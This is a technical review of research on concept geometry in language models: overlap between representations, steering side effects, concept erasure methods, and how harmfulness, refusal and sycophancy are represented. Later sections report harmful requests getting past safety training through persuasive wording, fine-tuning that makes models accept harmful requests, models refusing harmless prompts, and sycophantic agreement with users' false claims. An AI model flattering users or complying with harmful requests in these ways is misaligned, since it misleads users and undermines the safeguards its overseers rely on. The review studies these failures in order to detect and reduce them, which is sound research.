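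In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the direction separating nouns from verbs accounted for less than 1% of the squared length of the word vectors, which was still 4 to 13 times the chance level. Word identity and word class are therefore nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. Nouns and verbs are very different from concepts like good and kind, but the result shows that a model can represent two properties almost separately even though they are correlated in ordinary text.

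The interaction overlapped more with the other parts. For nouns and verbs, 11% to 24% of its squared length lay in the space spanned by the word and class vectors, compared with at most 2% to 6% expected by chance, depending on the model. The interaction also contained information about the class. After removing the word's average and the shared noun–verb direction, Houghton and colleagues could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% accuracy in one model and 94% in another, where guessing gives 50%. Two concepts can therefore have nearly orthogonal average directions and still be entangled in particular combinations, much like the agreement component in the theory of next-token prediction.

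Some of this interaction may come from the network rather than from language. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class contributed separately to the next token. Networks with a ReLU developed a detectable interaction in 45% of the runs where the language had none, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But the median interaction was only 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks, while the interaction for nouns and verbs in the language models reached 10% to 24% by the last layer.

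### How stable the pattern is

An overlap that appears in only one model might be an accident of training. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into the same prompts and computed how similar each model's vectors were for every pair of words. They then scored how closely these similarities agreed between two models, with 1 meaning that they were the same up to scale. For most of the model pairs they report, the score at matching depths stayed above 0.7 through most of the network.

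This suggests that the overall arrangement of concepts would pass Yao and colleagues' test of stability across training runs. The score does not measure the size of any particular overlap, and two models could score well overall but differ on a few concept pairs that matter for safety. The score also uses ordinary dot products within each model, so it still depends on the choice of inner product.

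Hu and colleagues argue that word co-occurrence alone does not explain the shared arrangement. Language models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with word2vec and GloVe, which learn from word co-occurrence. Agreement also fell when the researchers shuffled words between prompts. The comparison with word2vec and GloVe rules out simple co-occurrence as a full explanation. But language models learn from much richer statistics, such as word order and longer contexts, and those could still produce the shared arrangement.

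Kozlowski and Boutyline also compared each word's vector under a neutral prompt with its vector under prompts about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge. The prompts moved different words in different directions, and the largest common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones. The angle between two concepts may therefore depend on the prompt, which limits what a single cosine can show. Their prompts all concerned a word's meaning or associations, so their cosines may not hold when a model is processing a request that it could answer or refuse.

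### Whether overlap costs accuracy

Overlap might make it harder for a model to use two concepts together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search* with questions that combine two facts. A model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. They considered only cases where the model answered both single-fact questions correctly. They took the model's activation at the end of each single-fact question, subtracted the average activation for similar prompts, and measured overlap as the absolute cosine similarity between the two results.

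More overlap went with more errors on the combined question. The correlation between overlap and correctness was −0.21 in Llama 3.2 3B, −0.15 in OLMo 7B and −0.21 in Qwen2.5 14B. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether the model answers correctly. When Lu and colleagues averaged the questions in groups with similar overlap, the correlation's magnitude rose to more than 0.85, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. Overlap is therefore useful for choosing a set of difficult questions, but poor at predicting whether the model will get a particular one right.

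Comparing the activation for a fact in English with directions typical of another language showed the same relation in ten languages. The correlation with recalling the fact correctly in that language ranged from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch.

When the averages were not subtracted, the correlation for Llama's combined questions was +0.18. The kinds of question differed in typical overlap and in difficulty, which hid the negative relation within each kind. Comparing raw cosines across different kinds of concept could produce the same error.

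Overlap and errors might both result from something else, such as how often the facts appear in the training data, so these findings don't prove that overlap causes the errors. Lu and colleagues could not check this in the large models, but they could in small networks that they trained from scratch to follow commands such as "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, errors were more closely related to overlap than to how often the commands' parts appeared or co-occurred.

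Another of their experiments gives less support to the idea that overlap causes errors. They trained 75 networks on the same data with different random starting points. If a network's own angles caused its errors, they should predict those errors better than other networks' angles do. A network's own angles did predict better, but only slightly. On a ranking from 1 (worst) to 75 (best), they came 42nd on average, where chance would give 38th. Most of what the angles predicted was common to all the networks, which suggests that overlap largely reflects which combinations are hard to learn from that data.

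Overlap can also help, because correlated concepts can improve each other's readings. Lu and colleagues suggest this as one reason accuracy did not rise steadily among the tenth of questions with the most overlap in OLMo and Qwen. Their measure ignores the sign of the cosine, so it cannot distinguish concepts that reinforce each other from concepts that cancel. A causal test would change the angle between two activations while the model answers, keep everything else about them as similar as possible, and measure whether accuracy changes.

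### Side effect or inference

Spillover in the piano experiment may be correct behavior. A person who learns that a piano is beautiful might reasonably expect it to sound softer. If the model makes the same inference, softness should change when beauty does, and removing the spillover would make the model worse. At least three explanations for the spillover are possible, and they predict different results in further experiments.

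| Change to the experiment | If the antonyms share pleasantness | If the model's directions overlap | If later layers infer softness from beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the antonyms and answer words for pleasantness | Spillover disappears | Spillover remains | Spillover remains |
| Remove the softness axis from the steering vector | Spillover disappears | Spillover disappears | Spillover remains |
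| State in the prompt that the piano is hard | Spillover remains | Spillover remains | Spillover shrinks |

The last test works because direct evidence should override an inference. Its effects need to be measured in logits, since the model would be nearly certain of its answer before any steering. The explanations can be true at the same time, so the size of each change matters more than whether spillover disappears entirely.

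Comparing steering with ordinary text would help researchers judge whether a model's inference is reasonable. They could tell the model that the piano is beautiful, measure how much its softness rating rises, and compare this with the rise when steering increases its beauty rating by the same amount. Any extra softness under steering would be a side effect. They could also compare how much steering toward beauty changes softness ratings with how much steering toward softness changes beauty ratings, since people may infer softness from beauty more readily than the reverse. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered along every axis in each pair, so their data may already contain the answer.

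Random vectors would provide another control, as they did in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Researchers could steer with a vector that has the same cosine with the softness axis as the beauty axis does but is otherwise random. If this vector changed softness as much as the beauty axis does, overlap with the softness axis would be enough to explain the spillover.

Pan and colleagues ran a test close to the second one in the table. To correct a steering vector, they replace it with a mixture of all the steering vectors that has a dot product of zero with every vector except the target's. In case 2, this would mean steering A with (1, −0.75). They steered Llama 3.2 3B and asked another language model whether the steered or unsteered answer put more emphasis on each value. A score of 50% means no change.

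| Steering | Target value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Corrected vectors | 56.8% | 42.9% |

Pan and colleagues subtract the second column from the first and report an improvement from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. But on average the original vectors barely changed the emphasis on the other values, despite overlapping strongly. Most of the improvement came from reducing the emphasis on the other values below its normal level.

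This differs from the piano experiment, where larger cosines brought larger spillover. One possible reason is that answers have limited length, so more text about one value leaves less room for others, which could hide positive spillover from the original vectors. Another possibility is that later layers do not read the values along the steering vectors, in which case the correction would overshoot, as orthogonalizing u can in case 2.

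## Erasing one concept when another is correlated with it

Steering changes how strongly a concept shows in a model's activations, whereas concept erasure tries to remove the concept from them. Developers use erasure for fairness, such as stopping a program that screens job applications from using gender. Researchers also use it to test whether a model relies on a concept. If they erase the concept and the model's behaviour stays the same, the model was probably not using it. Both uses become difficult when the concept is correlated with information that should be kept, as gender is with profession.

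### Linear guardedness

The usual goal of erasure is linear guardedness. *LEACE* (2023) defines activations as linearly guarding a concept if no linear probe can predict the concept from them with less error than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex measure of error, including squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. Under a convex measure, the error of the average of several predictions is never larger than the average of their errors.

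The paper proves that activations linearly guard a concept, meaning that no linear probe can predict it better than a constant guess, exactly when the average activation is the same with the concept as without it. Suppose we replace every activation with its group's average. A linear probe's outputs then become group averages too, and its error does not rise because the loss is convex. If the two averages are equal, the probe now receives the same input for every text, so it can't beat a constant guess. If they differ, a probe that gives a small weight to the direction of the difference does beat one. Equal averages also mean that every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.

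### From repeated projections to a formula

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), the first widely used method for erasing a concept. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes each activation's component along the classifier's direction, and repeats both steps until a new classifier can't predict the concept. One round is rarely enough because several directions can each partly predict the concept.

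In case 1, INLP erases both concepts. The first classifier finds u, and removing that direction leaves (0, b). But B agrees with A in 80% of texts, so the second classifier predicts A from B, and the second round removes B, leaving (0, 0). Real activations have far more dimensions, but *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shortens them, so with enough rounds they also shrink to zero.

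*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which removes only the difference in means. For gender in word vectors, one such projection made gender about as hard to recover as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on one test of biased associations, though according to the paper it probably doesn't remove subtler forms of bias.

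RLACE is an adversarial method that trains a classifier to predict the concept and a projection to make the classifier fail. Like mean projection, it uses an orthogonal projection (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*). In case 1 both methods must remove the direction (1, 0.6), the contaminated difference-in-means estimate for A, because no other orthogonal projection that removes one direction makes the averages equal.

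LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces this training with a formula. For a concept with two values, it is

r(x) = x − m · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·m),

where x is the activation, μ is the average activation, m is the difference in means and w is the least-squares probe for the concept. LEACE reads the concept with the probe and subtracts a matching amount of the difference in means. The general version whitens the activations by their own covariance, removes the directions that covary with the concept, and reverses the whitening.

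LEACE makes the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance. To guard A, we have to subtract from each entry of the activation something with the same covariance with A as that entry. Among linear functions of the activation with that covariance, a multiple of the least-squares reading varies least. LEACE subtracts such a multiple from every entry, so it minimizes the change to each entry separately, and its change is the smallest under every inner product. Its result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, which complicates claims about angles, but it still depends on the sample of texts.

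LEACE's projection is usually oblique, meaning that it does not move activations at right angles to the subspace where they end up. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace, but guardedness specifies only the direction to remove and leaves the choice of subspace open. LEACE can therefore choose a subspace that lets it change the activations less than an orthogonal projection would.

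### What erasure costs in the two-concept example

In case 1, m is proportional to (1, 0.6) and w is (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts a × (1, 0.6) from (a, b) and leaves (0, b − 0.6a). The table compares the methods, and its correlations are those of the best linear readings of A and B after erasure.

| Method | What remains of (a, b) | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
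| Removing u only | (0, b) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean projection, RLACE | (b − 0.6a) × (−0.44, 0.74) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (0, b − 0.6a) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.36 |

Removing u leaves B intact, but B still predicts A. LEACE prevents this by removing the part of B that predicts A, and any other method that guards A must do the same. If a reading is uncorrelated with A, the squares of B's correlations with A and with that reading add up to at most 1. B's correlation with A is 0.6, so for any method its correlation with the reading is at most √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. If A and B had a correlation of 0.9, the limit would be 0.44.

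The angle between the concept directions doesn't affect this loss. In case 2, LEACE leaves (b − 0.6a)v, and the best reading of B again has a correlation of 0.8 with B. The mix of texts does affect the loss. If all four kinds of text are equally common, LEACE leaves B intact in both cases. But if we then apply the same edit to texts as they naturally occur, B again predicts A with a correlation of 0.6.

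Despite its name, linear guardedness also permits prediction with a simple threshold. After LEACE, texts with A have a reading of 0.4 if B is present and −1.6 if it is not, while texts without A have readings of 1.6 and −0.4, respectively. Both groups average 0, but guessing that A is present whenever the reading is positive is right for 80% of texts, as often as guessing A from B. A logistic probe would not find this rule because the rule's wrong guesses have the most extreme readings, which the probe's training penalizes heavily.

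### LEACE in language models

*LEACE* first tests the method on BERT, an older language model, with short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After LEACE, logistic regression could predict gender from the activations no better than chance, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. RLACE removed gender almost as well but took about 100 times as long, and INLP did worse.

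Erasing gender only partly closed the fairness gap, which is how much more often the classifier recognizes the profession of one gender than of the other. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after the classifier was retrained on the erased activations. The gap compares men and women in the same profession, whereas guardedness makes only their overall average activations equal. The classifier could therefore still use gender within professions.

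Another experiment tested whether BERT uses parts of speech, such as noun and verb, when it fills in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method also changed the conclusion. INLP removes so much else that its result is weak evidence about whether BERT uses parts of speech.

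Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. They fit it one layer at a time, since each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. Scrubbing with SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection, raised the error to 3.24.

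The paper concludes that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. This is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, LEACE raised the error to 3.57 and 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from guessing based only on how common each token is. Removing only part-of-speech information should leave a model able to use token frequency, so the scrubbing must have disrupted something more.

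### Keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE does not account for which other concepts matter. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters developed SPLINCE, first posted as SPLICE, for cases where an analyst can name a task to protect. It makes the smallest change to the activations that removes all their covariance with the unwanted concept and leaves their covariance with the task unchanged. It uses an oblique projection that removes the same direction as LEACE but keeps a different subspace.

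In case 1, with B as the task, SPLINCE leaves 1.56 × (b − 0.6a) × (0.6, 1). Its covariance with B is (0.6, 1), the same as before erasure. Both entries are multiples of b − 0.6a, so the correlation with B is still 0.8, as it was after LEACE. SPLINCE has amplified what was left of B without recovering what LEACE removed, and the mean squared change is 2.13, compared with 1.36 for LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on their outputs makes the same predictions, as long as training has a single best solution and doesn't penalize large weights. The choice of subspace matters if training does penalize large weights, since a weaker signal needs larger weights. It also matters if the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model.

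They tested the first situation on the biographies, erasing gender while preserving whether the person was a professor, and on online comments, erasing language while preserving toxicity. They strengthened the correlation in the training data and tested on data without it. The stronger the correlation, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL in overall accuracy and in worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task and concept labels.

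For the second situation, they studied how three Llama models choose between "he" and "she" after a profession. Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows how many times larger the odds of "he" become when each score rises by one unit.

| Model | Erasure | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
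| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in both models, but in Llama 2 7B it made the effect much stronger than it was originally. Both methods also pushed the stereotype effect slightly below 1, so a male stereotype now made "he" a little less likely. The running example suggests why, since in 1.56 × (b − 0.6a), B has a larger weight than before and A has a negative one. Holstege and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in photographs of faces when they erased smiling and preserved glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

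SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where protecting the covariance can require large changes. It matches LEACE only if the covariances with the task and the concept are orthogonal after whitening; being orthogonal in the original activations is not enough. In the running example, the cosine between them after whitening equals the correlation of 0.6, so the two methods differ.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much two concepts interfere by erasing one with LEACE and recording the relative drop in how well a probe can read the other. For A and B, the share of variance that a linear probe explains falls from 1 to 0.64, so the interference is 0.36. The interference can't be any lower on these texts while either concept is perfectly readable. When Pont and Garth trained a transformation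 to reduce interference before applying an existing erasure method, worst-group accuracy rose by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage of the erased concept.

### Leakage among texts that share the other concept

Guarding A across all texts doesn't guard it among texts with the same value of B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of inferring a sensitive attribute. Imputation is guessing A from a known B using only their correlation. Conditional leakage is inferring more about A from the activations than B alone provides. The table shows the second entry of the activation in case 1 after three kinds of erasure.

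| A | B | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.63 | −1 |

After LEACE, anyone who knows that B is present can tell whether A is too, because the entry is 0.4 with A and 1.6 without it. The same is true of SPLINCE. TC-LEACE, which He and colleagues propose, instead equalizes the average activations with and without A among texts with the same value of B. In case 1 it leaves (0.6b, b), which contains no information about A beyond what B provides, and B remains perfectly readable.

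He and colleagues prove that if A and B are correlated and a linear probe can still read B, no method can hide A from linear probes both across all texts and within each group (texts with B and texts without it). Suppose a linear probe cannot detect A within either group. The two groups still have different average activations, and A is more common in one of them. The average activations with and without A must therefore differ too, so a linear probe can detect A across all texts. A similar theorem covers methods that remove nonlinear information.

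In the hypothetical scenario for their main experiment, a hospital shares embeddings of chest radiographs, the vectors that an image model computes from them. Other hospitals should be able to use the embeddings to detect a collapsed lung, but not to tell whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The scores below are AUROCs, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

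| Embeddings | Linear detection of a collapsed lung | Tube detection by an attacker who knows the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| After TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.767 |

The LEACE embeddings would have passed the usual checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new images, an attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still fairly easy to detect. LEACE made linear detection of collapsed lungs much worse, and it hid the tube within diagnoses no better than TC-LEACE did.

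Neither method stopped nonlinear attacks, which account for most of this leakage. TC-LEACE also had little data for estimating one of its directions, because only about 100 images in each fitting set showed a tube without a collapsed lung. When He and colleagues fitted the methods directly to the released images, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

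They also tested an older method that subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, using each image's true label. This made the tube easier to detect within a diagnosis than in the original embeddings, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model. Much of the subtracted difference came from the diagnosis, so subtracting it only from the images with a tube created a new difference between them and other images with the same diagnosis.

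The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the concepts. In 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage. TC-LEACE preserved more of the task in the most strongly correlated third of pairs, but across all pairs its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

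### How much can survive perfect erasure

Perfect erasure requires the edited activations to be statistically independent of the concept, so that no probe of any kind can predict it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on how much information can survive. The limit is H(X|A), the uncertainty that remains about the activation X once the concept A is known. The derivation assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each determines the value of A.

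The four activations in the running example carry 1.72 bits of information. A accounts for 1 bit, so at most 0.72 bits can survive its erasure. An erasure function can reach this limit by recording only whether A and B agree. They agree in 80% of texts with A and 80% of texts without it, so this record gives no information about A. The paper shows more generally that the limit is reachable if the activations have the same set of probabilities, in any order, in texts with A as in texts without it. In this example, the probabilities are 80% and 20% in both groups.

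Knowing whether A and B agree reveals nothing about B either. The limit applies to information about the activation as a whole, but a user may care only about B. The limit for B comes from comparing texts with and without A. After perfect erasure, any method of guessing B from the activations must predict B equally often in both groups, but B actually occurs in 80% of texts with A and 20% of texts without it. The method must therefore be wrong in at least 30% of texts, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%, compared with 100% before erasure and 50% for random guessing.

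In the paper's comparison on artificial data, INLP and LEACE preserved much of the original information but left the concept detectable, while two nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost most of the other information. The paper's own method reached the theoretical limit when the groups' probabilities matched. With real activations, it has to estimate these probabilities from a limited sample.

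### Nonlinear erasure of sycophancy and safety

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to remove nonlinear information about a concept while keeping activations realistic. They assume the activations a model produces from ordinary inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Moving activations off this surface may damage other concepts, including ones the analyst has not labelled.

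MANCE trains a nonlinear probe for the unwanted concept and finds what change to each activation would alter the probe's prediction. It uses the closest unedited activations to estimate the surface that the activations lie on, and keeps only the part of the change that lies along this surface. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds, regularly training a new probe to find any remaining information about the concept. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the concept affects the variance of the activations.

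Avitan and colleagues tested it on the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each concept, they also measured a control that the edit should preserve: preferred answers for sycophancy, profession for gender, and helpfulness for safety. The table shows the average accuracy of a new nonlinear probe for the erased concept. For MANCE++, they selected the round with the least leakage among those that lowered control accuracy by at most five points.

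| Erased concept | Always guessing the more common value | After LEACE | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 51.2% |

LEACE alone therefore leaves a lot of information about all three concepts. Removing the two extra directions was almost enough for sycophancy, bringing the probe down to 56.3%, but gender and safety needed the nonlinear steps. Steps of similar size that didn't stay near the surface left more information and damaged the controls more often.

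To study the effect of correlation, Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes from image embeddings. As controls, they used either the five attributes most correlated with the erased one or the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated control was wearing lipstick, with an absolute correlation of about 0.8. The table shows the number of attributes for which each method reduced average accuracy on the controls by no more than one point.

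| Method | Least correlated controls | Most correlated controls |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| MANCE++ | 39 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

MANCE++ removed more information about the target, but both methods did more damage when the concepts were correlated. When a loss of up to three points was allowed, MANCE++ succeeded for 34 of the 40 attributes with correlated controls.

The gender results in language models are harder to interpret. After MANCE++, the probe could not predict gender at all, yet accuracy for profession fell by only 1.4 points on average. Avitan and colleagues describe gender and profession as strongly correlated. If the edited activations still show that someone is a nurse, one can infer that the person is probably a woman. So some information about gender probably survived in a form the probe did not detect. The probe was small, with 128 hidden units and at most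 200 training steps, and Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are measurements with a fixed type of probe, not guarantees.

### Two different goals

Making a concept unpredictable is the right goal if the harm comes from somebody inferring it, or if a fairness rule requires the same average score for two groups. Developers then have to accept losing some information about correlated concepts, and should measure leakage with nonlinear probes. But if recipients of the activations may also know the correlated concept, as with the diagnosis, developers should instead protect the sensitive attribute within each group defined by that concept.

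To test whether a model uses a concept, a researcher should remove only the model's own variable for it. Suppose in case 1 that A is a harmful request and B is a refusal. Later layers read refusal with (0, 1), so they don't use harmfulness. If the researcher erases harmfulness with LEACE fitted to the natural mix of texts, this reading changes from 1 to 0.4 for refused harmful requests and from 1 to 1.6 for refused harmless ones. The researcher would see the model's behaviour change and wrongly conclude that refusal depends on harmfulness. Fitting LEACE to a balanced set of texts avoids this error because the reading stays at 1 for both.

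TC-LEACE also leaves this reading unchanged, but it is less suitable if later layers do use harmfulness. If they read refusal with (0.5, 1), the reading is 1.5 for a harmful request that the model refuses. Balanced LEACE sets A to its average of 0, which lowers the reading to 1. The drop of 0.5 is the full contribution of harmfulness. TC-LEACE replaces A with the best guess from B, 0.6, so the reading falls only to 1.3. Both methods need labels for the two concepts and enough examples of every combination. In the part-of-speech experiments, LEACE was fitted to naturally occurring text, so some of the damage may come from losing other concepts correlated with parts of speech.

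## Steering and editing safety-relevant concepts

Most safety concepts are closely correlated with another concept in ordinary data. Models usually refuse harmful requests, and when a model agrees with a user, the user is usually right. To find out whether a model represents two such concepts separately, researchers have had to collect or construct cases in which one appears without the other.

### Harmfulness and refusal

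A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart using an ordinary set of prompts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed tokens that close the user's turn.

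At each position, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre was closer to requests that broke this pattern, such as harmful requests that the model answered. At the end of the request, these harmful requests lay near the other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they lay near the answered harmless requests. The activations therefore reflected harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second.

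Establishing this required the unusual requests. The standard estimate of each direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, and the two estimates differ only in token position. Because the concepts almost always occur together in those prompts, each estimate could mix the two. The unusual requests show which concept dominates at each position, but not that either direction is free of the other concept.

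Zhao and colleagues also found that steering the models along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made them refuse harmless requests. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The influence therefore ran only from judging a request harmful to refusing it, as developers want.

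The refusal half of this result is less certain, because a refusal might also contain the word "No". In the comments on a forum post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers, and said that the refusal direction may just elicit such words. Steering along it could therefore make "No" more likely regardless of how the model judges the request. Rewording the question so that "No" means "harmful" would test this. The harmfulness result does not have this problem, because "Certainly" is not a refusal word.

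Separating harmfulness from refusal is useful for detection. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether its activation at the end of the request is closer to the centre of the harmful or the harmless examples. On harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's safety training through persuasive wording, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. A detector based on refusal would miss these requests. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests.

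A single harmfulness vector may not cover every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise reports that subcategories of harm share a structured region but do not converge on one direction.

### Training the two to rise together

Detecting harm separately from refusal helps when a model fails to refuse, but developers would rather it refused. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to activate both the harm and refusal directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. They did this at the prompt positions Zhao and colleagues had studied and while the model was writing its reply. The training objective also had two terms to teach the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its replies to harmless prompts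 close to the original ones.

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The harmful prompts are of four kinds, all designed to get around safety training. XSTest and CoCoNot measure refusals of harmless prompts. The last column averages the scores on five capability tests.

| Model | Training | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused, XSTest | Refused, CoCoNot | Capability |
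|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7% |

Coupling the concepts made the models safer without making them refuse more harmless prompts overall. Ordinary fine-tuning lacked the term that preserved replies to harmless prompts, which may explain some of coupling's advantage over it.

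The cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers as a by-product of training. The objective has one term for activation along each direction and none for the angle between them, so orthogonal directions could satisfy it as long as harmful prompts activate both. Two concepts can therefore keep a useful link even if their directions don't overlap.

Coupling also has drawbacks. It strengthens recognition the model already has, so it helped least with prompts the model did not recognize as harmful. It may also make detectors like Latent Guard less useful. If recognition and refusal rise and fall together, a detector that reads recognition is less likely to catch a request that the model fails to refuse. Running such a detector on the harmful requests that a coupled model still fails to refuse would show whether this happens.

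### Sycophancy, agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the behaviors called sycophancy share a single representation inside a model. They distinguished sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and praise of the user. They built nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, using only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim. They varied whether the user was right independently of whether the reply contained praise, which removed a correlation that probably exists in natural conversations.

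In Qwen3-30B, the difference-in-means directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 at layer 25, then moved somewhat closer together from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer.

This pattern could arise without any direction for sycophancy. Let g be a direction for agreeing and t a direction for the user's claim being true, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. Then the estimate for genuine agreement is proportional to g + t, and the estimate for sycophantic agreement is proportional to g − t. If early layers represent only agreement, the two estimates are identical there. They separate once the model also represents whether the claim is true, and they reach a right angle when t is as long as g. A cosine of 0.07 would require t's squared length to be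 87% of g's. So the model may represent agreement and truth, and the analyst's two vectors may be mixtures of them.

Steering changed each behaviour much more than the others. The table gives averages across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Vector | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
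| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look that the two kinds of agreement are independent. Before steering, Qwen agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones, so steering towards sycophantic agreement could hardly raise genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. A single vector for agreeing would have produced the same pattern. The evidence that praise is independent is stronger, because praise could have risen when the researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement but hardly did.

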